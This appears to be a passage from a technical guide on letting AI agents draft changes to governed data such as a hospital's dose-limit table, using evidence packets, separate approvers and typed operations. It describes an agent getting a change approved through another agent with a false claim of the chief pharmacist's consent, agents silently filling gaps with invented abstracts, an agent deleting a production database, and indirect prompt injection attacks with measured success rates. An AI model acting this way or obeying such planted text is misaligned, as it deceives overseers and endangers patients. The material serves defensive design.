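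Restricting an agent's tools can lower its success rate. Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Its success rate, with three attempts allowed at each task, was 41.7% with a general-purpose command shell and 27.0% with only tools whose effects the software could undo or had limited in advance. An agent that drafts rows for a drug table needs a much smaller range of tools than one doing open-ended computer work, so restrictions would probably lower its success rate less.

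### Whether one agent may approve another's work

An organization might consider using a second agent as the approver because an agent can read a long proposal in seconds at any hour, and human reviewers also miss many errors. The second agent's separate account would satisfy a simple permissions check, but the separation could still be nominal in three ways.

An agent that can't approve a change may still get it approved by routing the request through another agent. Suppose the drafting agent can't approve changes but a "pharmacy assistant" agent can. The drafting agent claims that the chief pharmacist has already agreed and asks the assistant to approve the 3,000 mg limit. If the assistant complies, the log will show two identities, each acting within its permissions, although only the drafting agent made a judgement. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an agent looking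 for a way to finish its task may discover that the assistant approves such requests.

Restricting what passes between agents reduces the problem. Eisenach and colleagues describe a pattern in which an agent handles public bug reports without reading them. A program gives each report to a fresh agent with no permissions, asks it one question, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", treating any other reply as "unclear". An instruction planted in a report can still produce the wrong answer, but it can't send the first agent a new order. A checking agent at the hospital should likewise see the evidence packet and the proposal, without a covering note from the drafter.

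L3M's own review procedure is more permissive. Before an agent takes certain risky actions, a reviewer model with no tools judges whether the action is safe. If the reviewer objects, the agent can defend the action and the reviewer reconsiders. The software consults a human only if the two still disagree. In the Terminal-Bench runs, the reviewer accepted about two-thirds of the calls on first review. About nine in ten second rounds ended with a verdict of "safe", and only 2.4% of reviewed calls reached the point where a human would decide.

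Those reversals could mean that the proposing agent supplied facts the reviewer lacked, or that it persuaded the reviewer without new facts. The evaluation measured the overhead of review and its effect on task success but didn't count the harmful actions that got through, so its results don't show which explanation is correct. Eisenach and colleagues treat the tokens as the barrier and the review as an additional defence.

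A pharmacist who configures both the drafting agent and the approving agent can push a change through alone. So can a pharmacist who asks an agent for a lower limit and then approves the draft. Simon and Zurko's warning about one user with several accounts also applies to one user with several agents. The system should record who asked for each draft and who controls each agent, and the commit service should compare those names with the approver's.

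The remaining problem, which can be measured, is that both agents may run on the same model or on models that make the same mistakes.

### How often two models miss the same error

The formula in the previous section gave the chance that two checkers with the same miss rate both miss an error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general version for checkers with different miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

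*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

One study tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. In part of the study, each model's verdict came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

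The formula helps explain why. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of errors that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each checker's miss rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces that share to 2.0%. A hospital choosing a second model should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about who made it.

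Adding more models doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a task close to checking a dose proposal against a label: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

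*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same average correlation, an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

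An answer counts as wrong in this test if it disagrees with the majority of 100 human annotators, who were themselves divided on some items. People's errors also overlap, but Kohli's figure for human annotators was 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 for the models.

The correlation between models' errors varies by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These figures measure correlation between the sizes of forecasting errors, so they shouldn't be used in the formula for missed errors, but they suggest that models from three different companies may not give independent judgments.

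Many of these models are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, which lowers *p* but may not lower *ρ*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Newer models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

The hospital can test its own checkers on old proposals whose faults it already knows. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers, in which each model is given two statements, exactly one of which must be true. For the dose change, the statements could be "the new label lowers the limit for every patient" and "the new label leaves the limit unchanged for some patients". If two checkers both accept both statements, they share an error. In the models' written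 answers, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the setting. It can't expose a consistent misreading, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. An agent that has overlooked the condition about liver disease might well answer that way.

### A panel of agents without write access

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling changes to cloud systems, provides the best evidence in favour of agents checking agents. An agent submits a proposed change with its evidence, and a program selects a panel of two to seven checking agents, which the paper calls "validators". They use different underlying language models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each works in an isolated environment with a read-only copy of the relevant data and signs a vote on that exact proposal.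 Agents in certain roles can veto the proposal. Only a separate execution gate can make the change, and it first verifies the votes and recomputes which agents should have been on the panel.

He and Yu tested this on invented scenarios, such as deleting files from a volume that holds the only usable backup.

| Who checked the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
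| Fixed policy rules alone | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A panel with different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of copies did no better than an agent checking its own work, which fits the correlation figures. The mixed panel's success is more surprising, given Gorbett and colleagues' results. He and Yu's panel of copies used only a small, fast model, while the mixed panel also included two frontier models, which may partly explain the difference. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The roles also mattered, since unsafe approvals rose to 14.8% when He and Yu gave the checking agents generic roles. Asking one agent about backups and another about access rights may make their errors less alike than asking models from two companies the same question.

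The scenarios came from templates, and He and Yu wrote the rules that labelled them safe or unsafe, so 0.3% is not a rate to expect in a hospital. They also simulated checkers whose failures were more closely correlated. The mixed panel approved 0.8% of unsafe changes at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at a correlation of 1. They didn't measure the safety of human review, so the results can't show whether a panel is safer than a pharmacist.

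Their design lets the panel's votes authorise a change. For governed data, it is safer to let checking agents object but not approve. A wrong objection takes up some of the approver's time, while a wrong approval can put a bad dose limit into use. A hospital could let the panel approve a narrow class of low-risk, easily reversed changes, but only on the authority of a named person who has accepted the risk in advance and can withdraw permission.

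### What follows when agents match human experts

If people were plainly better than agents at the work they approve, the case for human approval would be weaker, because it would make sense for people to do the work themselves. The more pressing question now is what a person should contribute once an agent is as good as most of the staff.

In *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes*, Balhoff and Lapp (2026) repeated a 2018 comparison of human curators. The task was to translate written descriptions of animal anatomy, such as the shape of a tooth, into formal terms from four ontologies. Five agents worked with the source publications, the guide the human curators had used, and a validator that caught invented identifiers, obsolete terms and structural errors. Balhoff and Lapp compared the results with a reference set that the original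 curators had agreed on.

All five agents scored within the range of the three human curators on nearly every measure. The three strongest agents beat two of the curators on most measures, but the most highly trained curator still did better overall. The two best agents cost about $0.26 and $0.43 per anatomical feature, compared with an estimated $7.41 to $54.35 for a human curator.

This is good evidence for assigning drafting to agents. The reference set had been public since 2018, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training, though Balhoff and Lapp observed them looking up and comparing terms as they worked. The result also depends on the validator. Two smaller open-weight models run on a laptop invented identifiers or abandoned the validation step, and neither completed the task.

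It is much weaker evidence for letting agents approve changes. The scores measured how similar each annotation was to the reference, with partial credit for a related term. The 3,000 mg draft would probably score well, since it lacks only the condition about liver disease. Whether an error is dangerous depends on which part of the answer is wrong, and an average similarity score doesn't capture that.

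The study also left out the decision to add terms to an ontology. The original curators could request new terms when the existing ones were inadequate, but the agents received versions that already contained those additions. Adding a term changes the vocabulary for every later user, so a person should make that decision under the third question of the allocation test.

For routine annotations that are easy to correct, the results support approving changes by class and inspecting a sample instead of approving every item. For dose limits, they support moving the best expert from drafting to approval. The expert who outperformed every agent is the person most likely to notice what an agent has left out, and typing rows is a poor use of that expert's time.

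### Teams too small to separate every role

A small organisation can run as many separate agents as a large one, but it has fewer people to fill the human roles. It should therefore economise on those roles and keep every agent's permissions as strict as in the table above, since denying an agent write access requires no extra staff.

If several agents are too much trouble to maintain, the evidence agent and the drafting agent are the best pair to combine. The combined agent would be more exposed to planted text, but a validator and a person would still check its changes before they reached the table. Combining the drafter with the approver would remove that protection.

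If the hospital has two pharmacists, each can approve the changes that the other requested. If it has only one, that pharmacist can still approve changes that an agent found and drafted on its own schedule. For changes that the pharmacist requested, the hospital could borrow an approver from another department or a neighbouring hospital, as long as that person can read a drug label. If nobody is available, a non-urgent change can wait overnight before the same pharmacist looks at it again. The delay gives a tired pharmacist a second chance to notice an error, but it doesn't stop a dishonest pharmacist, so someone outside the pharmacy should review those changes afterwards.

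If the same pharmacist is also the only person who understands the validator's rules, an outside reviewer should approve changes to those rules, which happen far less often than changes to doses.

Small teams can also save time by approving routine changes in advance. AWS advises that each approval should name a particular command, resource or form of input, and that someone must be able to inspect and revoke it. An approval to replace a listed manufacturer's telephone number is narrow enough, but an approval to update the drug table would remove human oversight from the whole job.

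Changes that are easy to undo need less review beforehand, but the team has to consider everything a change sets off. Eisenach and colleagues note that their software can restore a file but can't take back anything that has already left the computer. The hospital could restore an old dose limit in seconds, but by then a doctor might already have prescribed a lower dose to get past the block.

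## Gathering the evidence

Every later step of a governed change depends on the evidence packet. The drafting agent works from it, the validator checks quotations against it, and the approver uses it to judge the proposal. If the packet holds only half a sentence from the drug label, all three can make the same mistake.

### From the trigger to a closed packet

At the hospital, the packet for the dose change comes together in six steps:

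1. A program notices that the manufacturer's label has a new digest and opens a packet. This trigger names the drug and asks whether its row is still correct. It doesn't suggest a new limit, which could bias the search.
2. The evidence agent searches a list of approved sources, such as the websites of the manufacturer and the medicines regulator. The pharmacy maintains the list, and the agent can't add to it.
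3. A program saves each source as a snapshot, a fixed copy with its version, retrieval time and digest.
4. The agent marks the passages that bear on the dose, and a program copies them from the snapshot.
5. The agent looks for evidence against a change, including in the label that prompted the search.
6. A program closes the packet by computing a digest of everything in it. Any later evidence goes into a new version of the packet.

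A link can't replace a snapshot, because the page behind it may change or disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations of sources that don't exist from citations of real sources that don't support the claim. A snapshot rules out a non-existent source, but somebody still has to read the passage to check that it supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research reports by 14 models. The links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest measure and fell as the models searched more deeply.

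The digest lets anyone check later whether the snapshot has changed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that a verifier recomputes the digest and compares it with the recorded one. If the two match, the snapshot hasn't changed since the digest was recorded, though its contents could already have been false or out of date.

For a PDF, the snapshot should include page images as well as the extracted text, because the two can differ. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), attacks using one-page PDFs succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts when Google's Gemini received extracted text, and in none of 25 through Gemini's web chat, which appeared to read an image of the page. A pharmacist looking at such a page might see nothing wrong.

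A model asked to copy a passage may alter it. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by numbering the lines of clinical guidelines, asking the model only for line numbers, and having a program rebuild the text. This worked better than asking the model to copy, and the results kept up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers. When prompted for the smallest safe set of sentences, the model returned less irrelevant text but systematically left things out.

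Selecting lines guarantees that the wording matches the source, but the passage may still be incomplete. The shortest guidelines in that study averaged about ten words a line, so one line often held less than a sentence. Suppose the drug label reads "In patients with liver disease, the total daily dose must not exceed 3,000 mg", with a line break after the comma. An agent that selected only the second line would lose the condition. The program should therefore extend every selection to whole sentences and keep the surrounding paragraph.

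The search for contrary evidence needs its own step because a model's general knowledge of drugs may be skewed toward their benefits. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports that general prose names a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits. Labels from the US Food and Drug Administration don't have this imbalance, but language models show the same one as general prose. At the hospital, the search finds a dosage table in the new label that still gives 4,000 mg for other adults. The packet would list the queries even if the search had found nothing, because an empty result from one hasty search is weak evidence.

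### The fields of the packet

| Field | In the dose packet |
|---|---|
| Trigger and question | New label detected; is the maximum daily dose still correct? |
| Current record | 4,000 mg for all patients, with the row's version number |
| Sources | The label and the regulator's notice, each with its publisher, version, effective date, retrieval time and digest |
| Exact passage | "In patients with liver disease, the total daily dose must not exceed 3,000 mg", with its page and section |
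| Surrounding text | The whole paragraph |
| Contrary evidence | The label's dosage table, which gives 4,000 mg for other adults |
| Searches | Every query and source, including those that produced nothing |
| Gaps and conflicts | None; the regulator's notice agrees with the label |
| Origin | The evidence agent's identity, model version and instructions |
| Closure | Time of closing and digest of the packet |

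*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a similar record for eligibility decisions, in which each criterion has a document identifier, a section path and a direct quotation. Keeping the surrounding text is worth the extra space because extracted claims can lose their context, as *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) warns.

### Read-only access and the approver's view

The evidence agent has read-only access, so a planted instruction can make it produce a bad packet but can't make it change a dose. A separate program saves the snapshots because an agent that could write to the archive could store a label it made up. The agent should also have no access to patient records, because it sends its search queries outside the hospital.

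*CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents built on small models, separates reading from writing in a similar way. A planner that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions commits to the write operations, and a reader with read-only tools looks up the information those operations need. Values that determine whom or what a write affects must come from the request. The hospital's trigger could fix the drug code in the same way, so that text in one drug's label couldn't redirect the change to another drug. The rule can't protect the dose, which has to come from the label.

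The approver must see the packet as well as the drafting agent's summary. If the agent overlooked the condition about liver disease when it drafted the row, it will probably leave the condition out of the summary too. A second model may also miss the omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes this "omission blindness" in models that check AI-written clinical notes. An approver who can read the original sentence may notice the omission, and can contest the evidence as well as the draft.

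### One agent or two

A single agent that gathers evidence and drafts the change is simpler to run and avoids losing information in a handoff. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined such losses in three systems whose agents search the web and write cited reports. They compared sampled sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received.

In two of the systems, 3.8% and 6.4% of extracted snippets had lost context they needed. When agents there wrote research notes in their own words, 70.8% and 46.6% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a note could fail in four ways, including a missing citation, and a snippet in only one. The judging model's labels for the sentences also matched those of human annotators on only 76% of a test sample. Still, when Hirsch and colleagues gave the main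 agent raw snippets instead of notes and told it to avoid uncited information, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about five percentage points.

The handoff is therefore a reason to pass on exact passages, but only a weak reason to use one agent. Using two agents keeps untrusted text away from the drafter and also makes the search fairer. An agent that also writes the draft may stop searching once it finds support for what it plans to write, whereas a separate evidence agent has no access to that plan.

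For dose limits, using separate agents to gather evidence and draft the change is worth the small extra cost. A pharmacy that uses one agent for both should still close the evidence packet before drafting starts, so that the agent can't later remove evidence that contradicts its draft.

### An evidence-first framework for infrastructure

*An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling* (Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues, 2026) applies similar principles to gas, water and electricity systems. The software it describes turns technical documents into a map of which components depend on which. A wrong link could mislead engineers about how a failure would spread.

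A program first divides each document into numbered records. Three language models then separately list components and dependencies, citing a record for each, and the software discards any claim with an invalid reference. Next, a grounding step matches the models' terms to an ontology's fixed vocabulary. A separate check tests whether the cited record supports the claim. A claim can fit the ontology and still fail this check, just as "3,000 mg for all patients" is a valid row even if the dose is wrong.

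When models disagree, the software keeps the conflicting values with their sources instead of taking a majority vote, and it never averages numbers. It also keeps claims that only one model found. It counts agreement between models separately from the number of supporting records, because three models reading one paragraph provide three interpretations of the same evidence. A person reviews the result before a program builds the final map.

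Nurjahan and colleagues used nine projects to test the stages before human review. The cited evidence supported 99.9% of the proposed components but only 46.8% of the 3,215 proposed dependencies. After further checks, 221 dependencies remained. Only six of them had been found by more than one model, so a majority rule would have discarded nearly all of them.

However, a claim that is kept may still be wrong. The software fully recovered only one of the 102 dependencies in a human-made reference set. The models were small, the matching was strict, and the reference left out ambiguous cases, so some unmatched claims may be true. Nurjahan and colleagues didn't measure how much human review improves the map or how long it takes. Their results support keeping disagreements visible but also suggest that this can leave reviewers with a lot of work.

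### CLARA and the testing of single assertions

The editors of the Cell Ontology (CL), a reference catalogue of cell types, use language models to draft definitions. CLARA (CL Accuracy Reference Agent), a tool built for the ontology, retrieves the references for a proposed term, splits the term's definition into single assertions, and checks whether the literature supports or contradicts each one (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2025, *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*).

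Splitting the text matters because a definition with four true statements and one false one can look well supported. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people with less expertise were more likely to accept a wrong definition. In a pilot with 689 assertions, CLARA's precision (the share of its findings that were right) and recall (the share it found of what it should have found) both exceeded 0.9. Tan and colleagues plan more extensive validation, and the archived project page, Cellular Semantics' *CLARA*, describes the software as a prototype.

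A tool like this could help with the dose table if each assertion included its scope. The label contradicts "the maximum is 3,000 mg for all patients", but a careless checker might accept "the maximum is 3,000 mg". CLARA works from the references attached to a term, so it can't replace a search for newer or contrary sources.

### Instructions hidden in sources

A prompt injection is called indirect when it reaches an agent through a document, web page or database record, and the model treats it as part of its task. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bug report that contains a description of a real fault, followed by an instruction to create a file called "backdoor.py". A doctored drug label could similarly contain an instruction to leave out the dosage table.

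One defence is to give the untrusted text to a quarantined model that cannot act, while a second model that has tools never sees the text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version in which the model with tools can move the quarantined model's results around but can't read them. Jacob and colleagues let the model with tools read typed extracts (numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list), which have no room for a new instruction.

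| Task | Success without and with the defence | Successful attacks without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

Bug fixing suffered because the wording of a report often matters, as it does in a drug label. A typed form with fields for the dose and unit but not the patient group would lose the condition about liver disease every time. The form needs a list of patient groups, with an "other" option that sends the packet to a pharmacist.

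*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to web pages. Its version can let free text through if the user approves it. On ten purpose-built websites, the protected agents did about as well as unprotected ones, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

Typed extracts can still contain false values, because an attacker who controls a page can make the quarantined model return 3,000 instead of 4,000. Eisenach and colleagues calculate that the three possible answers from their bug-report reader give the page at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence over the agent that acts, which is enough to change a "no" to a "yes".

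The hospital can reasonably give its drafting agent the full sentence from an approved label, because that agent can't write to the table. If the hospital also uses pages that anyone can edit, it should give the agent only typed extracts from them.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Some recent agents resist planted instructions well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tested two coding agents in the versions available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each for every model and mode. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data.

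| Product and mode | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios in advance, and the attacks were tuned against an older Claude model that wasn't tested. But the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Ten runs of one scenario also aren't ten independent tests. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, seeing no successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of about 4%.

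Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, asked for more independent confirmation and said he would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Less than three weeks later, he relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that an attack on auto mode with Opus 5, which hid harmful code in a compressed archive, worked 80% of the time. The attack is a good reason to keep the evidence agent read-only however well its model scores, although one targeted attack doesn't give an overall failure rate.

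### Signs of a faulty packet

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing source | An approved source has no snapshot, or a search ended in an error | Fail closed: don't start drafting |
| Superseded version | The publisher's current file has a different digest or version | Save the new file and open a new packet |
| Quotation cut short | The passage starts mid-sentence, or a nearby "only", "unless" or "in patients with" is missing | Restore the sentence and its paragraph |
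| One source counted twice | Two documents repeat the same wording or cite the same label | Count them as one source |
| Hidden text | The extracted text and the page image differ | Have a person inspect the file |
| One-sided search | The packet has no contrary evidence and few queries | Search again with different terms |

A superseded label is easy to miss because its snapshot still matches its digest. The program has to check the publisher's site again before the change goes through.

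A shortened quotation is harder for a program to detect because every remaining word matches the source. For example, "The total daily dose must not exceed 3,000 mg" would pass an exact text comparison even though it omits the opening words, "In patients with liver disease". The hospital's packet holds the full sentence, so if the drafting agent proposes 3,000 mg for everyone, the approver can see that the limit is for patients with liver disease.

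## Drafting the proposed change

The drafting agent turns a closed evidence packet into a proposal that a program can apply exactly and a pharmacist can read. At the hospital, the drug's row is at version 7, and the agent submits this record:

```json
{
  "proposal": "P-0318",
  "operation": "replace_limit",
  "target": {"table": "dose_limits", "row": "D-0417", "version": 7},
  "old": {"max_daily_dose": 4000, "unit": "mg", "patient_group": "all"},
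  "new": {"max_daily_dose": 3000, "unit": "mg", "patient_group": "all"},
  "reason": "The revised label lowers the maximum daily dose to 3,000 mg.",
  "evidence": {"packet": "E-0192", "passages": ["label-section-4-sentence-2"]},
  "undo": {"operation": "replace_limit", "version": 8, "restore_values_from": 7},
  "drafted_by": "drafting-agent",
  "requested_by": "label-monitor"
}
```

The agent has dropped the condition about liver disease. The required `patient_group` field didn't prevent the mistake, but it made it easier to find. The agent had to fill in the field and wrote "all", which a reader can see is false by checking the label. If the format had only a number and a unit, the reader would have to notice that something was missing.

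### What the fields do

The agent chooses the operation from a closed list that the pharmacy maintains. The list might allow it only to replace a limit, add a limit for one group of patients, retire a limit or correct a manufacturer's details. Here the agent chose the wrong operation. It should have added a 3,000 mg limit for patients with liver disease, which would have left the 4,000 mg limit in place for everyone else. When no operation fits, the agent should pass the packet to a pharmacist instead of using the closest one.

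The version number guards against changes made while the proposal awaits approval. Suppose the agent bases its proposal on version 7 of a row, a pharmacist corrects that row on Tuesday, creating version 8, and a colleague approves the proposal on Wednesday. The commit service refuses the change because version 7 is no longer current. Without the version number, the proposal would silently overwrite Tuesday's correction. Comparing only the old value would miss some changes, because a limit can go from 4,000 mg to 3,500 mg and back for reasons the agent never considered.

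A program should copy the version and old values from the table and work out the undo step. The agent adds nothing by retyping them and may get them wrong.

Retyping evidence is riskier still. *Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop for 37 curators of the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. In one exercise, the curators asked agents to add the abstracts of listed papers to a table. When some lookups failed and a substitute service returned truncated results, the agents filled the gaps with plausible abstracts from their training data without saying so, though many of the curators noticed. The hospital's proposal therefore only identifies passages in the evidence packet, and a program copies them, as before.

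The reason field deserves the least trust because it is the only one where the agent writes free text. In this proposal, the reason is fluently written but repeats the agent's mistake.

Undoing a change creates another version of the row and leaves the history intact. The undo step above works only if the row is still at version 8, so it can't overwrite a later correction. For a deletion, the proposal has to store the whole record, because that may be the only copy left. Some operations can't be undone, such as deleting a volume that also holds its own backups. Those should stay off the agent's list or go to the highest risk tier.

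### Typed operations and free-form scripts

The agent could instead write the change in SQL, the standard language for querying and editing databases:

```sql
UPDATE dose_limits SET max_daily_dose = 3000 WHERE row_id = 'D-0417';
```

This statement is shorter and has the same effect on the limit. But if the agent left out everything from `WHERE` onwards, it would still run and would set all 12,000 limits to 3,000. A longer script's effect can also depend on the data when it runs, so a reviewer has to work out the result. With `replace_limit`, the agent can change only one row, and the reviewer can read the old and new values directly.

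A typed operation can also rule out a kind of mistake. The editors of Mondo, an ontology of diseases, use an agent to edit its source files. *Dragon-AI-Agent PR Analysis* (2025) lists two cases in which the agent removed content when it should have added some. An agent limited to an operation that could only add a parent term couldn't have made that mistake.

Typed operations can still be easy to read. The Cell Ontology accepts edits written in Knowledge Graph Change Language. For example, a contributor can write "rename CL:0002075 to 'brush cell of tracheobronchial tree'" in a ticket. As Tan and colleagues explain, software then makes the edit and posts it for review, so biologists can propose precise changes without learning ontology software.

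However, a closed list can't cover every change. AI4Curation's *AI Instructors Guide* advises ontology editors to start with simple, mechanical requests, but says that agents can also write ad hoc code for some tasks. A complicated reorganisation may need such code. The safest way to allow a script is to run it on an isolated copy and treat the row-by-row differences as the proposal. The approver then judges the changes to the data instead of trying to predict them from the code.

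*Skill Issues* (Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to test agents. The platform it uses records the state produced by every write, so a program can compare an agent's changes with the expected ones step by step.

### Where a draft waits

A draft needs somewhere to wait that the live software doesn't read. There are three common choices.

| Place | How it works | Best for | Main weakness |
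|---|---|---|---|
| Staging table | Each proposal is a row in a separate table, and the commit service applies it after approval | Small edits to single records | Nobody can try the changed data without building a copy |
| Database branch | The agent edits an isolated version of the whole store | Changes that affect several tables or need a test run | Old branches pile up, and an agent may build on a bad one |
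| Pull request | The agent edits a copy of a text file and asks an editor to merge the differences | Ontologies and other data that people keep as text | Differences in large tables are hard to read |

The dose change affects only one row, so a staging table is enough. But staging protects the live data only if the agent's permissions don't extend beyond it. The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment when it deleted the production database. At the Gene Ontology workshop, the agents could edit real models of biological pathways, but the organisers had connected them only to a non-production server.

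### GitLake's branches and merges

Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GitLake*, describe a branching system built by the data company Bauplan. It works on a lakehouse, a store that keeps very large tables as files in cloud storage and lets people query them like a database. The design borrows from Git, the program that most software developers use to track versions of their code:

1. Every change to a table produces a new snapshot, and the older files stay as they were.
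2. A commit lists the current snapshot of every table at one moment.
3. A branch is a movable pointer to a commit. Creating one copies no data, and an agent that writes to its own branch leaves the main branch, which everyone else reads, unchanged.
4. A merge points the main branch to the new snapshots in a single step, so readers get all of the changes or none. This is what makes it atomic.

Atomic merges matter most when tables depend on each other. Suppose a job rebuilds three tables, each calculated from the one before, and crashes after the first. If the job had written directly to the main branch, people would see one new table and two old ones. GitLake runs each job on a temporary branch and merges it only if the whole job succeeds. If a bad change still gets through, someone can restore a table from an earlier commit.

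Bauplan's customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, and 95% of them take about 80 milliseconds or less to create. Only about ten in every 100,000 merge attempts conflict, but that rate wouldn't apply to a drug table. Code generates Bauplan's tables, so conflicts arise only when two people or agents change the same code at once, whereas pharmacists and agents would edit dose limits directly. A change can also be wrong and still merge without a conflict, as the 3,000 mg draft would.

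Sheng and colleagues also found a flaw in their own design by describing it in Alloy, a language for modelling systems, and searching for states that should be impossible. In the case they found, a job fails halfway and leaves its temporary branch open so that people can investigate. Another agent starts a new branch from that unfinished work and later merges it, which puts the half-updated tables into the main branch.

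Banning the creation of branches from other branches would fix the problem, but it would also stop an agent from fixing a failed job and resuming where it left off. Sheng and colleagues leave the problem for future work. For governed data, the commit service could, as a reasonable precaution, reject any branch whose history includes a failed job, unless the job has since run again from the start.

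They expect human checking to become the bottleneck. One experimental response is to let people query several unmerged branches at once. That may suit an analyst who wants a quick, provisional answer, but prescribing software needs one approved limit.

### Proof-carrying agents

*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on Bauplan's platform that tested whether an agent could repair a data pipeline without anyone having to trust the agent. A data pipeline is a chain of programs that turns source tables into finished ones. The idea came from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which the recipient of a program sets safety conditions in advance and the supplier has to provide evidence that the program meets them.

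Their pipeline made two tables from New York taxi records. To break it, they recreated a real incompatibility between the Python packages NumPy and pandas, which had caused crashes when NumPy 2.0 came out. They then gave an agent tools to read the logs, query tables, create branches and run the pipeline. When the agent finished, a verifier written by the data's owner examined the branch and returned true or false, and only a branch that passed could be merged.

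In a sample run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the logs, created debugging branches from production data and changed the package settings in code. Success rates varied greatly between models, and GPT-5-mini failed. Tagliabue and Greco report that the failures didn't disrupt the lakehouse. For separation of duties, this result is more useful than the success rates because it didn't depend on the agent being competent.

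The evidence is thin, however. Tagliabue and Greco tried one simulated fault, gave no success rates and presented the work as a demonstration of feasibility. Their "proof" is also weaker than the formal proof in the original technique, because the verifier tests whether the finished tables meet the owner's business requirements.

A crash is easy to test for, because the repaired pipeline either runs or doesn't. The 3,000 mg draft would be much harder to catch, because it is a well-formed row.

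The prototype also allows a change to be merged immediately after a passing verdict. Tagliabue and Greco point out that removing the agent's permission to merge into the main branch makes human review necessary. The hospital should remove that permission for changes to dose limits.

### The Cell Ontology

The Cell Ontology, whose December 2025 release contained 3,228 terms, has put agent drafting into regular use. Its editors manage the work on GitHub, a website for sharing and reviewing code. A new term goes through these steps:

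1. An editor or outside contributor opens a ticket. The form asks for a name, synonyms, a definition with references, the cell's location in the body and the contributor's researcher ID.
2. An editor assesses the request and settles any open questions. If the definition needs more support, the editor can have an AI search tool draft one from the literature, then check and correct it.
3. Once the ticket is complete, GitHub Copilot's agent edits the ontology and opens a pull request.
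4. Automated quality control looks for structural and logical errors.
5. A curator reviews the pull request and works with the agent on corrections until it is ready to merge.

On request, a program posts a plain-language list of the differences, including any changes to how the ontology classifies cells, so the curator doesn't have to read the ontology's source code.

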